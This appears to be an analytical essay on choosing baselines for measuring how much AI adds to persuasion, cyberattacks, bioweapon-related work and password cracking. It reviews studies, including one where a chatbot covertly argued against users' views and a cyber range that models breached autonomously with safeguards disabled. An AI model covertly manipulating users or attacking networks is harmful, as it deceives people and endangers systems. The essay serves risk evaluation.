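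| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Topics a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The shifts are relative to the control group, and on the same measure AI moved opinion by about 13 points.

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds at the same task. The canvassers came from a UK firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had three weeks' notice and voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for.

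The three stronger groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 times their persuasive effect relative to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50.

Experts are a harder comparison because they have both the skill and a reason to use it. A random worker paid £12 an hour may lose to an AI just because they aren't trying very hard. If the study had tested only those workers, it would have found AI about 2.7 times as persuasive as people, rather than the roughly 1.6 times it found against the debaters. The best human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's.

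A professional title doesn't guarantee a strong baseline, though. The tournament winners did about as well as the canvassers, who had far more experience and cost nearly six times as much per hour. The canvassers may be skilled mostly at talking to people, but in the experiment they had to type. The tournament selected people for success at the exact task in the experiment, which may be a cheaper way to find strong opponents than hiring on reputation.

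### Equal turns but unequal words

Both sides could take up to ten turns, but the AI could write much more in each one. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and groups that made more claims changed more minds. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims.

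In the second experiment, the team added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. This version made about 12 claims per conversation, and the AI's lead over the strongest debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 percent interval −1.7 to +1.6).

The two versions measure different things, just as password guessers can rank differently at equal guesses and at equal time. A campaign choosing between AI and paid staff would get the fast AI, so the unrestricted lead is the relevant one. But the study gives little evidence that AI argues better than a champion debater, sentence for sentence. Some of the lead may also come from the chat program, which stopped people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. Human campaigners who work by text message can paste in prepared answers.

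The AI had another advantage in the first experiment. The team had instructed it to provide a lot of information, the most effective strategy in earlier experiments, while the debaters had no feedback on how persuasive they were. For the second experiment, 43 debaters therefore came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how persuasive each of their conversations had been, and look up what the AI would have said instead.

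After coaching, the debaters made about 50% more claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to +2.5), and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

That one-point gain is the study's closest measure of how much AI improves a person's own performance. The other results measure how well AI performs in a person's place, which is uplift only for a campaign that would replace its staff. Extra practice, rather than coaching, could explain the gain, because no debaters came back without coaching for comparison. The study also had no group that consulted an AI during the conversations, as campaign staff might.

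### Three times the donations

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK. The firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as before.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The paper described AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers in its June version, and more than three times as effective in the revised version.

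The ratio is much less certain than the difference. The AI raised 14.7 pence more than the canvassers, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the gap stays fixed at 14.7 pence, the ratio is about 11 at the bottom of that range and 2.3 at the top. This rough calculation shows that the ratio has the same weakness as Anthropic's ratios.

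"Three times as effective" also refers to the *extra* money given, compared with the control group. Suppose people in the control group gave 30 pence on average. The canvassers' group would have given about 37 pence and the AI group about 51, so the charity would have received 1.4 times as much from the AI group as from the canvassers' group.

Comparing AI with human canvassers per conversation favours the humans in one respect, because it leaves out their pay. Canvassers were paid £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23, far more than anyone could donate. A charity that compared costs would find a much larger advantage for AI, provided people were as willing to talk to it as to a human.

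### Persuasion outside the experiment

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 people who replied about the policy positions, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision after about four and a half months.

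Changes in opinion seem to fade gradually. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. It also found that conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same AI. A study can therefore report quite different effects for the same model depending on whether people talk to it or read its message, and on when researchers measure their opinions.

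Whether the persuasion was open made the largest difference. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

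Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. In standard deviations, which compare an effect with the usual spread of opinion, the figures were 0.034 and 0.36. The open conversation's effect was therefore about 21 times as large in percentage points and 11 times as large in standard deviations. These ratios differ partly because the percentages are rounded.

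The covert effect may also be zero. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce the error, but probably not enough to estimate such a small effect precisely.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to treat Hackenburg and colleagues' 13 points as a forecast. Their participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger, which most voters wouldn't do.

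But the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, so its effect might have been small because it had few chances to persuade, rather than because its arguments were weak. A campaign that sends text messages can raise the subject itself, and some recipients will reply. The November result is good evidence about one kind of hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use, but much weaker evidence about campaigns that contact people directly.

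*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar split. Models told to argue a side had a clear effect, but ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. The paper also found that the average effect was at least as large as that of campaign advertisements. Advertisements are an easy standard to beat per person, since one study it cites found that they moved vote choice by only 0.7 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Campaigns use them because they reach people who would never agree to a conversation.

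*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with standard campaign methods on cost, counting both the work of reaching voters and the chance of convincing them. This is closer to the choice a campaign faces than a test in which both persuaders already have a willing listener.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in the LessWrong essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world. The essay is right that large effects, if common, should have become visible somewhere. But a small effect could easily go unnoticed, because nobody randomly assigns voters during a real campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for text conversations, though the effect of this use is unknown.

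The revised version of their paper makes a narrower claim than the first. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quoted the original conclusion that AI beat "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". The new conclusion refers to "the expert humans we tested", and both it and the new title limit the claim to text-based conversation. The narrower wording fits the study better because the canvassers had no paid preparation and the team tested nobody face to face.

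### A network with no planted way in

AISI's security result of December 2026 came from Zero Energy, its hardest *cyber range* (a simulated computer network for testing attacks). Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find, and its defences were much stronger.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

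| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five-hour figure in Constantin's headline comes from one run, which took about a third of the median time. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this network, because they would happen less than one time in twenty if the true success rate were below about 78 percent.

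AISI had turned the models' safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what ordinary users can do with them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems they should have had to work to reach.

These conditions made the task easier. Others may have made it harder, since Zero Energy was small and tidy, with none of the old systems and careless users that help attackers in real companies. The setup error probably can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have had the same extra access and still failed every time.

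### The missing human team

Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. No results for human experts or conventional tools on Zero Energy appear to be public. The only comparison, with GPT-5.6 Sol, measures progress between models. The successes therefore show what the models can do, but not how much uplift they provide.

AISI's 12 successes out of 12 don't show whether AI gives attackers a new ability or only a huge saving. If a professional team with the same starting access could get in within two days for $20,000, AI would offer only the saving. If the team failed after a month, AI would have done something that skilled attackers couldn't.

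AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether models can autonomously find and use a way in. AISI was not trying to measure uplift, so it did not need a human team. Judging whether a model has crossed a fixed capability threshold does not require one either, and AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

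A person who can give such a model a goal and leave it running doesn't need much skill. Novices in the biology trials often did worse than the model alone, but on Zero Energy the model did all the work. A novice without AI would almost certainly fail on a hardened network, so the uplift for a novice with an unrestricted model could be very large. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the novice could get a model without safeguards, run it properly and obtain the same starting access. It also doesn't cover how much a professional team would gain.

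The missing comparison looks practical, since a professional team could try the same network under the same conditions, including the setup error. The team would have to be new to the network. SpecterOps, the security firm that helped AISI build Zero Energy, would know too much about the design, just as KoreLogic's analysts would have known the passwords in a famous leak.

Other security tests also use an older model as their baseline. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of its hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "elite" challenges. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Because a test on a single network has an all-or-nothing result, it can make a gradual improvement look sudden.

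AISI does use human experts in its *time horizons*, which describe the difficulty of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take an expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's February 2026 estimate allowed models 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments they read and write. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the earlier limit would have stopped it after about 3 percent of them, and an evaluator might have recorded a failure. A token limit can therefore decide the result, as a guess budget can in password cracking. Time horizons still don't measure uplift, because AISI uses the experts' times only to rate how hard the tasks are.

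### People doing security work with AI

AISI has also reported on its staff's use of AI to look for mistakes in how its cloud systems were set up. It found that methods with more human involvement gave more conclusive and useful results. This suggests that skilled people and models may do better together than models do alone, at least in defence. But AISI presents the exercise as a case study, and no comparable group searched the same systems without AI. The staff might have found some of the same mistakes in the same time with ordinary tools.

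RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which AISI commissioned, comes closer to addressing the missing question. It is a human uplift study of how access to AI affects offensive security work by people below expert level. Zero Energy had no human participants, so the two tests complement each other. But RAND published its study in May, and AISI didn't test GPT-6.2 Astra until November. An effect measured with the earlier models could be far smaller than the effect of a system that can complete the whole attack itself.

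## Choosing the non-AI baseline

Hitaj and colleagues compared PassGAN with a stock set of rules. Hong and colleagues compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and AISI compared its newest models with an older one. Each team measured what something new added, but their baselines differ so much that readers need to identify each one before comparing the results.

### A ladder of baselines

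The possible baselines can be roughly ranked from weakest to strongest. The weakest is a person with no help. A tool with its default settings and ordinary internet use come next, followed by a well-configured tool, then several tools combined. The strongest is a skilled professional who can adapt during the task.

| Baseline | Password studies | Tests of AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| No help | – | Control groups in the persuasion experiments |
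| Tool as shipped, or badly set up | John the Ripper's default rules in 2009; Best64 against PassGAN; Hashcat's stock rules against FLA; Hashcat and John the Ripper in MAYA | Unprepared online workers as persuaders |
| Ordinary internet use | – | The Active Site trial; most tasks in Zhang and colleagues; the Los Alamos pilot; weapons planning at RAND, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon |
| Well-configured tool | Hashcat with an expert's rules in 2015; the PCFG and Markov model against FLA | The one task for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key paper |
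| Several tools pooled | The four-tool pool of 2015; the cheap combinations that Parish and colleagues tried | – |
| Skilled professional | KoreLogic in 2015 | Canvassers and champion debaters; biology experts with a third of the novices' time |
| No non-AI comparison | Home Security Heroes in 2023 | Zero Energy |

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists, among earlier trials, a classroom exercise that also belongs in the bottom row. Chatbots supplied relevant dual-use information, but there was no controlled estimate of what they added.

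The order of the rungs isn't strict, because someone with an ordinary internet connection and a free afternoon may come across an expert's rules and use them. A test against a high rung can still be unfair if the experts get too little time. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers need to be more rigorous and more open about their human baselines.

Misuse tests mostly use the ordinary internet as the non-AI baseline, and a few use professionals. Almost none use a baseline between the two. In biology, the equivalent of a well-configured password-cracking tool might be an internet connection plus a good reading list. One small comparison of this kind, on the virology task that came with its key paper, found no benefit from AI, which is a good reason to test intermediate baselines more often.

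### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found the same problem in physics, so password researchers weren't unusually careless. It reviewed papers that use neural networks to solve the equations describing how fluids move. Ordinary software has solved these equations for decades, so the main reason to use a neural network is speed.

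They proposed two rules for a fair comparison:

1. Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
2. Compare the network with an efficient conventional method for that problem.

Researchers often broke the first rule by timing their network against the very accurate solver that had produced its training data. A conventional solver can also run faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer, usually by using a coarser spatial grid. Comparing a rough run of a solver with a precise run of the same solver could therefore show a large speedup without any network. The second rule is harder to follow because the best method varies by equation, and even specialists find it difficult to predict.

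Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 (79 percent) broke at least one rule. Another two may have done so, and 14 passed. The papers that passed tended to report smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine, the new baseline was at least a hundred times as fast as the one in the paper, and in seven it beat the neural network. One network went from 24 times faster than its baseline to ten times slower. The speed-up reported in the most-cited paper fell from about a thousand times to seven. That is still a real improvement, so a strong baseline doesn't always eliminate the gain.

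The ten were mostly well-known papers on simple problems, so the failure rate of seven in ten may not hold for all such claims. The two physicists also made the judgements themselves, though they passed a paper when they were unsure.

According to the review, the baselines are weak partly because machine-learning researchers often don't know the older field well, and its specialists publish few benchmarks that would help them. The other cause is researchers' freedom to choose what to compare and report, combined with a preference for good news. Among the 76 papers with a favourable result, 80 percent mentioned speed or cost relative to conventional methods in the abstract. The review also sampled 60 papers on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than conventional methods, and only 8 percent of those abstracts mentioned relative speed or cost.

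PassGAN's comparison with Best64 broke both rules, since the guess budgets were unequal and better sets of cracking rules were available. In misuse testing, the baseline may instead be too strong. A company that tests its own model for danger usually hopes to find a small gain, whereas a researcher with a new method hopes for a large one. The company therefore has a motive to pick a baseline that exceeds what the people it worries about could do without AI.

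### The best method and the actor's own alternative

A baseline can be too strong for the question an evaluator wants to answer. Testing whether AI extends what is possible requires a comparison with the best that anyone can do without it. But if the question is whether AI widens access, the comparison needs to be with what a particular person would actually have used without it.

The standard advice is sound when the baseline is meant to be the best available method. Lee, Gitter and colleagues (2021) warn in *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* against comparing a tuned neural network with an older method on its default settings, since the older method would probably benefit from tuning too. They consider a comparison informative only when researchers have tuned both methods equally well.

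Following that advice in a study of access could remove the effect the study is looking for. A chatbot might be unable to guess passwords but able to help a beginner configure Hashcat as skillfully as the expert whose rules Ur and colleagues borrowed in 2015. It would add nothing for the expert, who already cracks 30 percent of the Complex passwords, but the beginner, who would never have changed the defaults, would go from 2 percent to 30. An evaluator who tuned the beginner's copy of Hashcat beforehand, to be fair to the older tool, would measure no uplift, even though the chatbot's help with tuning is itself uplift.

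The realistic alternative to PassGAN was a well-configured Hashcat, because someone able to train PassGAN could also download a good public rule set. Aaron Jones, who tests clients' security by attacking it, did both for Coalfire's *Baselining PassGAN* (2020), which tried PassGAN and three statistical guessers on about 208,000 real hashes. The PassGAN paper had come without code, so Jones had to adapt other people's, and each training session took 10 to 12 hours. Ordinary users' reliance on stock rules would be a poor reason to choose Best64, as Hitaj and colleagues did, because those users weren't going to train PassGAN either.

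Jones saw little reason to spend days training a tool when a word list and rules could find far more passwords in 20 minutes. Jones left the guessers on their default settings, so the comparison was not a fair test of the methods. It is better evidence of what a busy professional would choose.

An actor's own baseline should assume the same skill, time and money that using the AI requires. Evaluators need to measure this baseline because people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. In the Active Site trial, the internet-only participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping.

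Neither comparison can replace the other. A model that outperforms experts may do much less for a novice who doesn't know what to ask, and the imaginary chatbot helps novices a lot but experts not at all. A large gain on either comparison is enough reason to worry, but a claim that a model adds little risk needs both, unless it is explicitly about one kind of actor.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) considers different types of attackers separately across cybersecurity. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by the least capable attackers to espionage by the most capable. For each, it estimates the risk as if nobody used AI, then adds AI's effect. These are estimates rather than trial results, but they account for the different alternatives to AI available to a petty fraudster and an intelligence service.

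### A novice with a weekend

If the person of concern is a novice with one free weekend, the main comparison is with similar novices who have the same weekend and an ordinary internet connection. A professional team's score is of little use for measuring uplift here, because the novice can't hire such a team.

The time limit has to be realistic too. In the Active Site trial, AI seemed to speed up the work of growing cells, so the gap in success rates might have been larger with a shorter time limit and might have disappeared with a much longer one.

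The result would be more useful with a third group that has no AI but is given the right documents or tools that are already set up. If this group did as well as the AI group, AI probably helped mostly by finding documents and setting up tools, and a good published guide could do the same. If it did much worse, the model must have helped in some other way, perhaps by answering questions as problems arose.

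The strongest baseline matters again if the AI does the whole job, as it did on Zero Energy. In that case, comparing two novices doesn't show whether AI has extended what is possible, so the evaluator also needs a professional team as a baseline.

### A well-funded team

For password cracking, a rich team more or less needs only the strongest baseline, because anyone with enough money could buy the best help by hiring a firm like KoreLogic.

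Even a well-funded team may be unable to hire the best specialists to help build a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bases one of its thresholds on this problem, using the case of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to develop a new kind of chemical or biological weapon that would otherwise require one of the world's top specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds.

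The model might add nothing compared with such a specialist. But without the model, the team would try to recruit a specialist, probably fail, and carry on without one. The model could make a great difference compared with that. Even a well-funded team using the model therefore needs to be compared with both a similar team without AI, to measure the uplift, and a team that includes a specialist, to find out how much of the specialist's work the model can replace.

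Romero-Severson and colleagues note that uplift to groups and institutions matters for a different threat model from uplift to individuals. Results from novices working alone are a poor guide to group or institutional uplift. People working together can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, which leaves less for AI to add, but they may also be better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

### When the control group has AI too

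Internet-only groups are harder to arrange than they used to be, because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Blocking the well-known chatbots doesn't remove those answers. Participants in a long trial could also use AI on their own phones when they go home in the evening.

If some of the control group get AI's help anyway, the trial underestimates the uplift. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 10 to 30 percent, and 40 percent of the internet-only group get its full benefit through their search engine. That group's success rate will be

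0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

The measured gain is then 12 percentage points when the true gain is 20. In general, if a share c of the control group gets the full benefit, the measured gain is (1 − c) times the true gain.

Active Site took more care than most to keep AI out of its baseline. The organisers supplied the participants' laptops and blocked language models, email and messaging on both the laptops and the network. In the exit survey, only 4 of the 76 internet-only participants reported using AI to help with the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion. Even if all four had received AI's full benefit, a true 20-point gain would have measured about 19. Participants may have under-reported AI use because the rules forbade it, but a great many would have had to do so to hide a large effect.

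Keeping AI out of the control group also makes it less realistic, because a person planning an attack in 2026 has AI in their search engine. The search engine's AI answers belong in the control group if the study measures what one new model adds to what people already have, but they contaminate it if the study measures what AI in general has added.

### The moving baseline

If the baseline includes existing AI, small gains can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows. Suppose a novice has a 5 percent chance of succeeding at something dangerous without AI, and five successive models each add 3 percentage points. A developer that compares each model with the previous one will find a 3-point gain every time, and might reasonably call it small. By the fifth release the chance is 20 percent, four times what it was without AI.

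*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses the term "post-AI baseline" for one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's main objection to this baseline is that each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. A pre-AI baseline would show the whole increase in risk.

Still, a developer deciding about one release needs to know what difference that release will make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, restricting a new one will annoy honest users and barely slow attackers.

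The argument is strongest when the existing model has open weights, because nobody can recall it. A closed model is a much less permanent part of the baseline, because its developer can withdraw it within hours. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with others can be useful, but rejects justifying each open release by the last one. Every such release would permanently raise the baseline for the next. The comparison can also go out of date after release because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, others can fine-tune an open model in ways that weaken its protections.

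Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can make the comparison reliably. A company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's model is equally dangerous has to know how capable that model is and how well its safeguards work, and rivals keep much of this secret. Even if the company is right, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. A would-be attacker who has heard of only one famous chatbot does not meet the first condition. Williams and colleagues add that an airline would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

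A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, criticizes the concept of marginal risk as a way of justifying unacceptable risks. One participant in the discussion suggests that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply gives the example of three developers who are each, independently, 80 percent likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. If one developer stops, it is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, even though disaster is almost certain and the three of them are the only cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how, as a result, each company might act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

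These are good objections to using a post-AI baseline alone, but they don't show that the comparison is useless. A developer could publish a model's gain over both baselines. The gain over a world without modern AI indicates how much danger AI has created so far, while the gain over what is already available indicates how much one company's restraint would achieve. If the second gain is small, that may be a reason to release the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe.

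### What developers and lawmakers count

Some current policies fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices who want to make known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's example of a baseline for its threshold on new weapons is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

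The difference in wording matters more than the two-year gap between the baselines. OpenAI's limits every tool to what existed in 2021, so if laboratory kits or ordinary software have improved since then, a strict comparison would attribute those improvements to AI too. Anthropic's limits only the AI to what existed in 2023, which isolates AI's effect better. Both baselines will become harder to test against over time, because evaluators can block new models but can't easily recreate the old internet.

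SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, includes a non-AI baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Other models' outputs therefore don't raise the baseline, and a developer can't excuse dangerous information by showing that a rival's chatbot also provides it.

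But the exclusion covers any publicly accessible information, even if a novice would not find or understand it. The internet-only novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could search the whole internet and still got nearly every question wrong. OpenAI's framework handles this better, since one of its examples is information that a non-specialist would struggle to obtain from the open internet or manuals.

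Other companies use baselines that can change over time. In their October 2025 review, Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Microsoft included currently available open-weight models in its baseline, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised it for making its risk assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk. Amazon compared its models with public research and "existing tools", which might include other AI.

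The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Those conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, though OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

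Anthropic used to promise to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Under the version of its policy in force since July, Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the total is small. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that this honesty is better than commitments a company wouldn't keep, but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

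## Measuring the added effect and stating the result

Once an evaluator has chosen the baseline, the added effect of an AI system is a subtraction:

uplift = success with AI and existing tools − success with the best non-AI use of the same time, money and skill

The AI side keeps its existing tools because someone who gains access to a chatbot can still use a search engine. The non-AI side gets equal resources because the benefit of any extra hours or training on the AI side would otherwise count as an effect of AI. "Best" means the best that the people of concern could manage, which may be well below what an expert could do.

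NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, defines uplift studies more loosely, as measuring whether AI helps people carry out tasks relative to a "status quo", such as using the internet. A status quo baseline is easier to set up, but it reflects what people do now, and they might do better with the same extra time or money as the AI group.

Giving both groups equal resources can be difficult. In the Active Site trial, everyone took a four-hour course on language models, including the half who then had no access to one. Training both groups is sensible, since *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a course for the AI group alone could also teach that group some of the subject. But the internet-only group got nothing useful from those four hours, and might have gained more from a course on searching the scientific literature. The lost time hardly matters next to 156 hours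 in the laboratory, but could greatly affect the result of a one-day trial.

### The difference and the ratio

Suppose an AI-assisted method guesses 33 percent of a set of passwords. These invented results compare it with the same older tool before and after an expert sets it up:

| Baseline | Baseline score | AI score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, default rules | 2% | 33% | 31 points | 16.5 |
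| Older tool, expert's rules | 30% | 33% | 3 points | 1.1 |

The AI method is the same in both rows, but a report could truthfully describe it as 16.5 times as good as the older tool or as 10 percent better.

The difference in success rates shows how many extra successes to expect from a given number of attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the AI method would produce 310 more than the badly configured tool and 30 more than the well-configured one. The ratio shows how many times more likely each attempt is to succeed. When success is rare, the ratio can be large even though the difference is small. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 percent is only 0.2 percentage points, but it triples the success rate. That would mean 2,000 more successes in a million attempts, but probably no more in ten.

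Ratios are also less stable when the baseline is low, as the donation experiment showed. A high baseline limits the ratio, since no method can succeed more than about 3.3 times as often as one that works 30 percent of the time. It is safest to publish both success rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

### The gain from combining methods

An attacker who already has one method may want to add another. The obvious way to measure what AI contributes is to compare the results with and without it:

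apparent gain = success with A and AI − success with A alone

Here A is the existing method. The apparent gain is almost always positive, because a second attempt at the unsolved cases can hardly do worse than no attempt. The fair comparison, as in Weir's objection to PassGAN, adds something to both sides:

combined gain = success with A and AI − success with A and B

B is a non-AI addition to A that costs as much as the AI. Suppose A guesses 300 of 1,000 passwords and the AI method guesses 330, including 250 that A also guesses. Together they guess 380, an apparent gain of 80 passwords, or 27 percent, over A alone. If B is a second set of rules that guesses 65 new passwords, A and B together guess 365, and the combined gain from AI is only 15. If B guesses 90 new passwords instead, the combined gain is −10. The attacker would then do better adding B than adding AI, even though the AI method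 alone guesses more passwords than A alone.

B can be the same tool as A, because running A for longer or paying someone to improve its settings may be the best use of the money. The costs should include generating the guesses, hashing them and any skilled labour, so two methods that make the same number of guesses may not cost the same.

The same reasoning applies to the biology trials, which gave the AI group something extra and the internet-only group nothing in its place, so they measured the apparent gain. This is a smaller problem than it was for PassGAN, because a chatbot subscription costs little and few other purchases at that price would help a novice much. But a cheap addition can still be valuable. In 2015, expert rules that researchers got for free by asking raised Hashcat's score on Complex passwords from 2 to 30 percent.

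### Curves, time and labour

A single success rate depends on when the evaluator stops. In this invented trial, novices attempt a task with or without AI:

| Hours worked | Internet only | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| 20 | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| 40 | 12% | 25% | 13 points |
| 80 | 25% | 34% | 9 points |
| 160 | 38% | 40% | 2 points |

Comparing the groups within a row gives the uplift for a fixed amount of time, which is largest at 40 hours and almost gone by 160. A quarter of the AI group succeed within 40 hours and a quarter of the internet-only group within 80, so AI halves the time needed to reach that success rate. The final row matters most for people with no deadline, and the earlier rows matter most for people who would give up or get caught before then.

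Researchers can collect such a curve without recruiting more people. Zhang and colleagues had participants record their best answer so far and their confidence in it at regular intervals, partly to see when AI stopped helping. For tests of AI systems working alone, the budget could be money or tokens instead of hours.

Even with a full curve, the measured effect can depend on how researchers summarise it. In the Active Site trial, the AI group reached 50 percent success at growing cells two weeks earlier than the internet-only group. But Hong and colleagues put the average time saved at about six days, measured over the whole trial and including people who never succeeded. They also point out that participants worked on several tasks at once, so the dates reflect overall progress rather than speed on any one task.

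A project can finish a week earlier because AI did some of the work or because people worked longer days, so a trial should measure both elapsed time and hours worked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines from 2026, recommends logging active and idle time as well as when each task starts and ends. Hours worked should include time spent checking and correcting the AI's output. Some participants in the Los Alamos pilot reported that ChatGPT's long answers slowed them down. The two groups in the Active Site trial reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout.

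AI can also make people faster without making them more accurate. The Active Site participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate.

### Reliability and partial progress

A method that works 30 percent of the time has an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of working at least once in five independent attempts. Someone guessing passwords offline can keep trying until a guess works, but an intruder whose first failure sets off an alarm may not get a second attempt. A trial should therefore report success on the first attempt as well as success by the end. Participants in the Active Site trial had unlimited attempts, and those with AI needed fewer to grow cells, an advantage that the final success rate doesn't show.

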